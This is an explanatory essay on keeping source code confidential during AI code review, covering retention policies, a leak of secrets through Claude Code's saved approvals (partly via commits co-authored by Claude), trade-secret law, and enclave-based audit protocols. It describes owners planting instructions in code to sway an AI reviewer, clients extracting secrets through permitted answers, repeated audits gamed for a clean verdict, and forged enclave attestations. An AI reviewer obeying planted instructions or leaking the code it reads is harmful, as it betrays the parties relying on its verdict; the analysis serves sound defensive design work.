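Even under zero retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may keep a flagged session for up to two years. The exception for flagged sessions could matter more for code review than for most uses, because a detailed discussion of how to exploit a flaw may look like preparation for an attack.

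### The court order against OpenAI

A court can also override a provider's promise to delete data on schedule. The New York Times had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's answers preserved as possible evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had asked it to delete.

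The order covered ordinary API customers as well as most ChatGPT plans. A company that used OpenAI's API to review its code could no longer count on OpenAI to delete its data after 30 days, even though the company had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The order concerned the model's outputs, but an AI reviewer's output often quotes the code.

OpenAI objected, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI went back to its usual deletion schedule. It still had to retain what it had already preserved and keep preserving data from accounts the news organisations had identified.

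The order didn't affect API customers whose contracts provided for zero retention, because OpenAI had no stored logs of their requests to preserve. A 30-day deletion schedule didn't give the same protection, because a court can stop a company from deleting records it already holds.

### Passwords saved with an approval

In November 2026, the security company Apiiro reported that Claude Code users had been publishing their own passwords by accident. Claude Code normally asks before it runs a shell command. When a user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the approval in a settings file in the project folder. The saved rule can be the exact command, including any password in it.

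The file is meant to stay on the developer's computer. Claude Code adds it to that computer's list of files for Git to ignore, but not to the project's list. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the protection therefore doesn't follow the project to another computer. Ignoring the file also has no effect if someone has already committed it, so Claude Code saves each new approval in a file that Git is tracking.

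Press reports give different counts. Smith (2026), in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*, uses the total. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122 secrets in the local settings files and another 1,160 elsewhere, which adds up to only 2,282. The breakdown of Apiiro's results in IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026) resolves the difference:

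- Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of the local settings file. Of these, 1,122 files contained at least one secret, and together they held 1,379.
- Older versions of the file, shared settings files, saved agent conversations and similar records contained another 1,160 secrets. Of these, 734 were in older versions of the local file and no longer in the current one.
- The total is 1,379 + 1,160 = 2,539 secrets, in 1,994 repositories.

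InfoQ's first figure is therefore a count of files, not secrets.

Apiiro, which sells security products, counted a value if it matched a known key format or appeared with the address of a public server. It didn't try to use any of the credentials, but one company confirmed that its key still worked. Others probably do too, because owners often leave leaked credentials active. In Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026), half of the working credentials found in public code had been exposed for at least 784 days. That scan covered all kinds of leaks, so it doesn't show what share of the credentials Apiiro found were active.

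Secret scanners would have caught only some of these leaks. Two popular ones, gitleaks and TruffleHog, both missed 215 of the 1,122 files. A password typed into a database command can look like any other word.

Boris Cherny, Anthropic's head of Claude Code, replied that Claude Code automatically ignores the file, so "the files were manually created and checked in." Apiiro's evidence casts doubt on that as a full explanation. According to Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026), Apiiro traced 1,105 repositories and found that in 539 of them, a commit listing Claude as co-author had changed the file. This doesn't prove that Claude first added the file or that the user hadn't asked for the commit, but it suggests that Claude often helped publish the contents. Cherny said his team was considering a basic secret scan and better handling in auto mode,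 but gave no date.

A user had reported the problem to Anthropic earlier, in August 2025, and a bot closed the report in January 2026 after 60 days without activity. The security company Lakera later found the same file in 428 of roughly 46,500 published npm packages, and 33 of the files held working credentials, according to bdtechtalks in *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*.

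Deleting the file leaves the password in the project's history and in other people's copies. Apiiro found 211 forks that still held the same secrets as the original projects. The owner therefore has to replace the password first and clean up afterwards.

A supplier who hands over a project folder for review may also hand over this file. The client's reviewer and the company that provides its model could then receive the supplier's database password along with the code.

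### What trade-secret law asks of the owner

If a secret algorithm leaks, its owner can't make the leak harmless by replacing it, as they could with a password. Trade-secret law may give the owner a claim against someone who takes or misuses the algorithm, provided the owner protected it beforehand.

The American definition of a trade secret, in 18 U.S.C. 1839, covers programs and code. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The EU's Directive 2016/943 similarly requires that the information is secret, that it has commercial value because it is secret, and that the person lawfully in control of it has taken "reasonable steps under the circumstances" to keep it secret.

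Neither law requires an owner to keep code entirely to itself, so sending it to a reviewer doesn't automatically end the protection. That depends mainly on whether the recipient has a duty to keep the code confidential. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court said that an owner who discloses a trade secret to people with no such duty loses the property right in it.

A company that reviews code under business terms with a confidentiality clause is therefore in a much better position than one whose developers paste it into personal accounts that allow training. The owner would benefit from a written duty of confidentiality that covers both the reviewing company and the model provider, and from a record of which tools received the code. Choosing the shortest available retention period would also be useful evidence of care, though neither law explicitly requires it.

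When a client reviews a supplier's code, the secret belongs to the supplier. If the contract forbids the client from sharing the code with third parties, sending it to a model provider may be a breach even if the provider deletes the code immediately. The client should get the supplier's permission before the review.

The law is also a weak remedy once a leak has spread. Both laws allow people to develop the same thing independently or to discover it by reverse-engineering a product they lawfully have. Once the code is generally known, it's no longer a secret. A successful lawsuit can bring compensation, but competitors will still know the code.

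### Running the model on the owner's machines

An owner can avoid the model provider by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own computers. The provider then has no copy of the code to keep, lose in a breach or preserve for somebody else's lawsuit. The owner can also enforce this by disconnecting the machine from the internet.

Changing the model doesn't remove the other copies. The software around it may still save transcripts, build an index, record approved commands or fetch web pages. An employee can still read the logs, and a court can order the owner to preserve them, although the owner would at least know about the order. A company that runs a local model but posts the review findings on GitHub still sends out the most sensitive conclusions, even though the full prompts stay on its own systems.

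An owner with enough hardware gives up a moderate amount of capability by using an open-weight model. The best open-weight models are months behind the best commercial ones. But the largest of them need servers with several expensive AI chips, and the small models that fit on a laptop are much weaker. A weaker model may still find common mistakes but miss a flaw that depends on code in several files.

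A local model may also be easier to mislead, as the open-weight Qwen3 VL was in the prompt injection competition, and the owner loses provider-run checks such as Anthropic's probes. These drawbacks matter a great deal when the model reviews a supplier's code, but little when it reviews a company's own code and the company trusts everyone who contributed to it.

Strict privacy also limits capability in the cloud. Customers who insist on ordinary zero retention generally can't use Fable, so the fair comparison is between a local model and the best cloud model their privacy rules allow. Some services offer a middle option by running models in secure enclaves.

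A cloud reviewer with zero retention adds a fairly small risk for a company that already stores its code on GitHub, and the better model is probably worth that risk. The case for a local model is strongest when the code has never left the owner's machines, or when a supplier's contract forbids it from leaving.

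## Reviewing code that the client may not see

A supplier that runs a model on its own machines can review its code without showing it to anyone, but the client then has to trust the supplier's report of the result. The supplier could have reviewed different code or made up the verdict. A prospective buyer or a regulator may want better evidence, and the supplier may still refuse to hand over the code.

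One option is for an AI reviewer to read the code and tell the client only the verdict. The reviewer has to resist manipulation by both the owner, who may plant instructions in the code to win a favourable verdict, and the client, who may use questions to extract the code.

### A hostage at the supplier's site

Researchers worked on this problem long before language models could review code. *Verification Across Intellectual Property Boundaries*, which Chaki, Schallhart and Veith first presented in 2007, sets two goals, conformance and secrecy. Conformance means the client can check that the program it bought comes from source code that passed the review. Secrecy means the client learns nothing about the source code except the result of the review.

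They named their protocol after the amanat, a noble prisoner held hostage as part of a contract. The client sends an expert to live at the supplier's site and check the code there. The supplier censors everything the expert sends out, and the expert never leaves. Few people would take that job, so the protocol gives it to a server:

1. The client puts a secret signing key on the server, and both parties agree on the compiler and checking tools it will run.
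2. The supplier gives the server the source code. The server compiles it, runs the checks and signs a certificate that covers both the compiled program and the verdict.
3. The server's output goes to the supplier, who makes sure that it contains only what the parties agreed on. The supplier can delay or block any message, so the server can't leak information through its timing either.
4. The supplier forwards the results, and the client checks the signature.

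The signature could leak part of the code. Signing requires random numbers, and a rigged server could choose numbers that encode it. The protocol therefore lets the supplier check that the server chose the numbers before it received the code. The client also needs to know that the supplier can't open the server and take the key, so the server has to be kept by a trusted third party or in a sealed box.

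Chaki and colleagues proved that the protocol meets both goals under standard cryptographic assumptions. They also required that nothing the supplier provides can cause the tools to reach a wrong verdict. For example, a supplier may include a mathematical proof that the code is correct, because a proof checker rejects a faulty proof. A language model doesn't meet this requirement, since an author's description of the code can change its verdict. If the checking tool were a model misled in this way, the server would follow the protocol and still sign the wrong verdict.

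### What an enclave adds

A secure enclave does much the same job as the sealed box, but inside an ordinary server. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key that the machine's owner can't read. It also computes a hash of the enclave's software, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes, and signs the hash with a key derived from the secret numbers. Anyone can check this signed statement, called the attestation, against certificates that the manufacturer publishes.

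A hash is useful only to someone who knows which software it belongs to, so the reviewer's software has to be public, and an outsider must be able to rebuild it and get the same hash. The person checking also sends a fresh random number for the chip to include in its attestation, so the host can't pass off an old attestation as new.

In *Trusted And Confidential Program Analysis*, Liu, Antonino and colleagues (2021) used an AMD enclave for a job like the amanat's. The supplier checks the enclave's attestation and sends its source code encrypted. The enclave analyses the code with conventional tools and signs a certificate. On 33 test cases, the enclave added 139.3% to the running time and 54.8% to the memory use, which seems acceptable for a check the client runs once per release. In the main version, the client owns the machine, so the supplier relies entirely on the chip to keep its code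 from the client.

### Forty questions and four answers

Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, puts an agent in the enclave, so the client can ask about things that conventional tools can't check, such as whether the code does what a document describes. An audit goes like this:

1. The owner sets the limits, for example 40 questions from the client and 50 requests for files or searches per question. The owner then starts the reviewer in an enclave.
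2. The owner computes a hash of every file and gives the reviewer a signed list. If the owner later supplies a file that doesn't match its hash, the audit stops.
3. Both parties check the attestation, so each knows which software will run.
4. The client sends a question. The agent lists, searches and reads the owner's files until it can answer.
5. A conventional filter allows only four answers: true, false, unsure or error. The client gets no explanation.
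6. The owner and the reviewer sign the answer together with a fingerprint of everything that has passed between them.

The client usually has a broad question, so it runs its own model to break the question into narrow ones, choosing each based on the answers so far.

The fingerprint in step 6 comes from a hash chain. If qᵢ is the agent's i-th request, aᵢ is the owner's reply and H is the hash function, then

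Hᵢ = H(Hᵢ₋₁ ‖ qᵢ ‖ aᵢ)

where ‖ means joining the pieces together. The chain starts from the signed list of files and the limits. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so nobody can alter an old request or reply without changing every hash after it.

### How much can 80 bits reveal?

A client could use prompt injection to make the agent quote the code, but the filter would block the quotation. The client can still extract information through the permitted answers, by asking about a secret one piece at a time. If A is the set of possible answers, each answer carries at most log₂|A| bits. A session of K questions therefore reveals at most

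K × log₂|A| = 40 × log₂ 4 = 40 × 2 = 80 bits

Rowstron's conclusion that a client can't reconstruct a 256-bit key holds only for a single session, which would leave at least 176 bits unknown. Four sessions can carry 320 bits, enough for the whole key. Even a client who could only get "true" and "false" as answers would need just seven sessions. The owner therefore has to cap the total number of questions across all sessions, including those of other clients who might be sharing answers. The owner can enforce this cap because it approves every session.

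Eighty bits is still far less than a written review can carry. GitHub accepts comments of up to 65,536 characters. If each character is one of 64 symbols, it carries 6 bits, so a comment of the maximum length carries 65,536 × 6 = 393,216 bits.

| Output | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| One session of 40 answers | 80 bits |
| Ten findings in the fixed format of the two-job design | About 200 bits |
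| One free-text comment | 393,216 bits, or about 49 kilobytes |

A single comment could therefore contain more than a thousand lines of code, and in a public repository anyone could read it.

The bound measures the amount of information but not its value. From a single "true", a competitor could learn that a product uses a certain algorithm, or an attacker could learn that it has a certain unfixed flaw. Rowstron suggests that the owner could approve each question in advance. This would stop obvious attempts to extract secrets, but it would also let the owner reject awkward questions, so a client should be suspicious of a refusal.

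The bound also leaves out timing. If the client could reliably tell eight different response times apart, each reply would carry three more bits, and a session could reveal 200 bits instead of 80. The reviewer could prevent this by always taking the same time to answer. Rowstron gives 20 minutes as an example but did not implement a fixed response time. At that pace, 40 questions would take more than 13 hours.

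### Proving an attack after the fact

The owner's best attack is to plant instructions in the files. The reviewer has to read those files, so Rowstron doesn't try to keep such instructions out. He relies on the record of the audit to deter owners from planting them. The owner commits to the exact files before the audit and signs the history of what the reviewer read. If a dispute reaches court, the owner can't plausibly deny that a file with a hidden instruction was part of the audit.

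This could deter a supplier that has a contract and a reputation to lose, but it does little for a client who never becomes suspicious. The client receives "true" and sees neither the files nor the agent's reasoning. At the end of the session, the client gets a copy of the full record, but the reviewer encrypts it so that only the owner can open it. The client would have to persuade the owner, or a judge, to reveal the contents.

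Rowstron also proposes that the client ask the model whether the code contains a prompt injection. The question is easy to ask, but the injection may have misled the model that answers it. Some attacks would be hard to prove even with the full record. For example, a comment that falsely calls a line safe is evidence of fraud only if the owner knew it was false.

### A test on 21 repositories

Rowstron tried the system on the public code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as if it were private. The client's model had five questions about each repository:

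- Does the code implement what the paper describes?
- Is there good evidence that the paper's results came from this code?
- Does the code seem complete and tested?
- Is it of production or prototype quality?
- Does it implement all its cryptography correctly?

Gemini 3 Pro Preview did the reviewing, and each audit took between 20 and 85 minutes.

The expected answer to the first two questions was "yes", and the system gave it in 37 of 42 cases. A person checked the other five answers, and they seemed correct. One repository, for example, lacked the changes to the Linux kernel that its paper described. As a control, the researcher paired each repository with a randomly chosen wrong paper. All 42 answers became "no", so the system had not been answering "yes" by default.

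Of the 63 answers to the other three questions, 18 (29%) changed, even though those questions are about the code alone and the wrong paper shouldn't have affected them. (Rowstron puts the share at under 20%, which is right only if the total includes the first two questions.) The cryptography question, the closest of the five to a security review, was the least stable. Its answer changed for 8 of the 21 repositories, from "no" to "yes" in four of them. An owner allowed to repeat the audit might get a better result without planting anything.

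Gemini CLI, with full access to the code and the papers, gave a second opinion. It agreed with all 42 answers to the first two questions but disagreed with 11 of the others. The system had called one repository complete and a good prototype, but Gemini CLI found that its source files were empty skeletons. Both tools used Gemini models, so when they agree, they may be making the same mistake.

The test provides less evidence about secrecy. The computer had no suitable enclave, so the experiment emulated both the enclave and the attestation. The model ran on Google's servers, so Google received whatever the agent read and could retain it under its usual terms. Attestation would cover the software that called the model but not the model itself. A small open-weight model could run inside the enclave, though it would probably give worse answers. Seven of the 21 audits needed more than 40 questions,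 and the longest needed 54, so those seven would not have fit in a single session with the 80-bit limit.

No experiment included planted instructions, but Rowstron proved, in a formal model of the protocol, that any injected text the reviewer reads ends up in the signed record. The proof doesn't address whether the model obeys the text. When the system audited its own code, it rated the project's attempt to extract information through the reviewer as "low quality". An earlier self-audit was more useful because it showed that the draft paper described limits on questions that the code did not yet have.

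### Is the reviewed code the code that runs?

In Agentic Witnessing, the owner commits to a set of files but could still deliver a program built from different ones. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) closes this gap with two certificates, each signed by an enclave.

The first enclave compiles the source code using a technique that Hugenroth and colleagues introduced in 2025. Its certificate contains a hash of the source code, a hash of the build settings and a fingerprint of the finished program. The second enclave audits the source code. Its certificate contains the same two hashes, the audit settings and the verdict.

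The client checks that the source and build hashes are the same in both certificates, and that the fingerprint of the finished program matches the one reported by the machine now running it. If everything matches, the running program was built from the code that received the verdict. This achieves the 2007 conformance goal while showing the client only hashes, the audit settings and the verdict.

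The owner decides which certificates to show, however, and could run twenty audits and present the best one. Imamura acknowledges that a certificate for one audit doesn't prove that no other audit failed. He advises clients to specify the audit settings, which stops an owner from choosing a lenient tool but not from repeating the same audit. Repetition can help the owner when a language model does the review, because its answers vary. If the model misses a certain flaw in 10% of independent runs, an owner who runs it 22 times has about a 90% chance of at least one clean verdict. A client could prevent this by starting the audit itself, or by requiring the enclave to log each run publicly before reading the code.

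The owner can also practise against the auditing software. It has to be public so that the client can check its hash, so the owner can run a private copy and revise the code until it passes. In the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues, this worked almost every time against the ordinary AI reviewers. The question-and-answer design has an advantage because the owner doesn't know in advance what the client will ask.

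Imamura's prototype checked the syntax of a Python script and ran Bandit, a conventional security scanner, in an Intel enclave. It produced a valid audit certificate but did not include the build certificate or the final comparison. The prototype used no language model, and persuasive prose doesn't affect a scanner like Bandit. But many scanners let programmers silence a warning with a special comment, so a client would need audit settings that turn this feature off.

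### A correct certificate for a wrong verdict

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that a trusted computer can certify that a particular output came from running a particular program on a particular input. This attestation does not show that the program did what its user wanted. The gap between the two is usually small for a compiler or a proof checker. It is large for a language model, because the trusted computer can run the right model on the right files and the model can still misjudge the code because one of the files contains a false statement.

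Zero-knowledge proofs would rely on mathematics instead of the hardware, so the client wouldn't have to trust a chip manufacturer. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement about a secret is true without revealing the secret. An owner could in principle prove that it has code with a certain hash and that a certain auditing program returns "pass" on that code.

Chaki and colleagues rejected zero-knowledge proofs because most checking tools couldn't produce the detailed formal proofs they would need. Imamura rejected them in 2026 because the work of producing or checking one grows with the complexity of the computation, which makes them impractical for a software build or a review by a large model. An enclave runs the same tools almost unchanged and slows them by a roughly constant factor. Even faster proofs wouldn't protect the verdict if the model were misled, because they would only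 establish that it had output "pass".

Ordinary mathematical proofs may be more useful. In Imamura's design, the owner can give the enclave a private proof that the code has some property, and a conventional checker inside verifies it. The client learns that the property holds but sees neither the code nor the proof. A comment planted in the code can't make a sound checker accept an invalid proof. The method works only for properties that someone can state precisely and prove, such as that a program never reads outside its own memory, and not for broader judgments, such as that the login system is well designed.

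### Who should own the machine?

These designs assume that the person who controls the machine can't break into the enclave. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) did so with second-hand equipment costing less than $1,000. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and observed the encrypted data passing through. The encryption on these servers is deterministic, so the same data in the same place always looks the same when encrypted. They used these patterns to recover the key that an up-to-date Intel machine uses to prove its attestations are genuine.

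With that key, they could sign an attestation for software that wasn't running in an enclave. They also passed Nvidia's attestation for graphics processors while running the work unprotected. In a code review, an owner with such a key could write its own verdict and sign it as though the enclave had produced it.

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't fix the encryption on current processors with an update. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the company's enclaves are not meant to withstand physical attacks of this type. That position is reasonable for a guarded data centre, but not when the server belongs to a party with a stake in the result.

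The equipment has since become cheaper. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device, built from $159 of parts, that an attacker can install in minutes. It makes the memory ignore selected writes, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. The researchers used it on Intel's enclaves for virtual machines to give a rogue machine the attestation of a trusted one.

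Other attacks on enclaves need no device attached to the memory. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two against AMD's enclaves. Mior requires control of the server's low-level software and a component such as a graphics card. It let researchers read and change an enclave's memory in all 1,000 attempts, and forge attestations. Skyfall recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. AMD dated its fixes 12 August, but customers get them through server makers, whose updates AMD scheduled for November and December. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software attack on an older AMD processor that extracted the root secret behind its attestation keys.

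An attacker may be able to obtain source code without breaking the enclave. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could redirect a connection after the user had checked a genuine enclave. The user then encrypts data for the attacker's machine, so a code owner could do every check correctly and still send the attacker the source code. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

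Neither party to a review should therefore own the machine that hosts the enclave, because the code's owner has a reason to forge the verdict and the client has a reason to steal the code. Imamura recommends a neutral host, preferably a cloud provider, because outsiders can't easily get into its data centres. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also notes that guarded data centres resist physical attacks better. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that a technician, someone in the supply chain or a law enforcement order could still give an attacker access. For most commercial reviews these risks seem smaller than the risk of trusting the other side, but the parties again rely on a third party, much as in one version of the amanat protocol.

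Audit certificates also expire early when the manufacturer revokes the vulnerable firmware version they were issued under. The owner then has to update the machine and repeat the audit.

### The same problem in AI safety tests

A similar conflict arises when an evaluator tests a developer's AI model for safety. The evaluator wants to keep its test prompts secret, because a developer who sees them might train the model on them, even by accident, and raise its score. The developer wants to keep the evaluator from seeing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

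Trask and colleagues tested a solution with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and unused prompts from AILuminate, a private safety benchmark. The model and the prompts went into an enclave with an Nvidia H100 graphics processor on Google's cloud. AVERI, an institute that evaluates AI systems, encrypted the prompts, then decrypted and judged the model's outputs. Unlike the test of Agentic Witnessing, this one used a real enclave, and two organisations each put in something they wanted to protect.

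The pilot matters for code review because the whole model ran inside the enclave. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that Nvidia's enclaves protect prompts, weights and generated text on the processors and on the links between them. A reviewer built this way could use a proprietary model without sending the code to the model's developer in readable form. Flash Lite fitted on one graphics processor, but the largest models need many linked machines, which Trask and colleagues leave for future work. They say the main difficulty now is the legal agreements and code review, since the enclave adds less than 5% computing overhead.

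AVERI, the evaluator, also had to accept some gaps. Each side may hide parts of its code from the other, provided that the hidden parts call only approved functions that can't send data out. Gemini's software relied on proprietary functions that the team couldn't replace in time, so not all the code could be checked this way, and AVERI agreed to go ahead knowing this. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, so AVERI's assurance depended partly on the company whose model it was testing.

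A list of approved functions is a good way to stop hidden code from leaking data, because a program normally has to call a function to send anything. It wouldn't protect a code reviewer's verdict, because a sentence planted in a comment could influence the verdict without calling any function.
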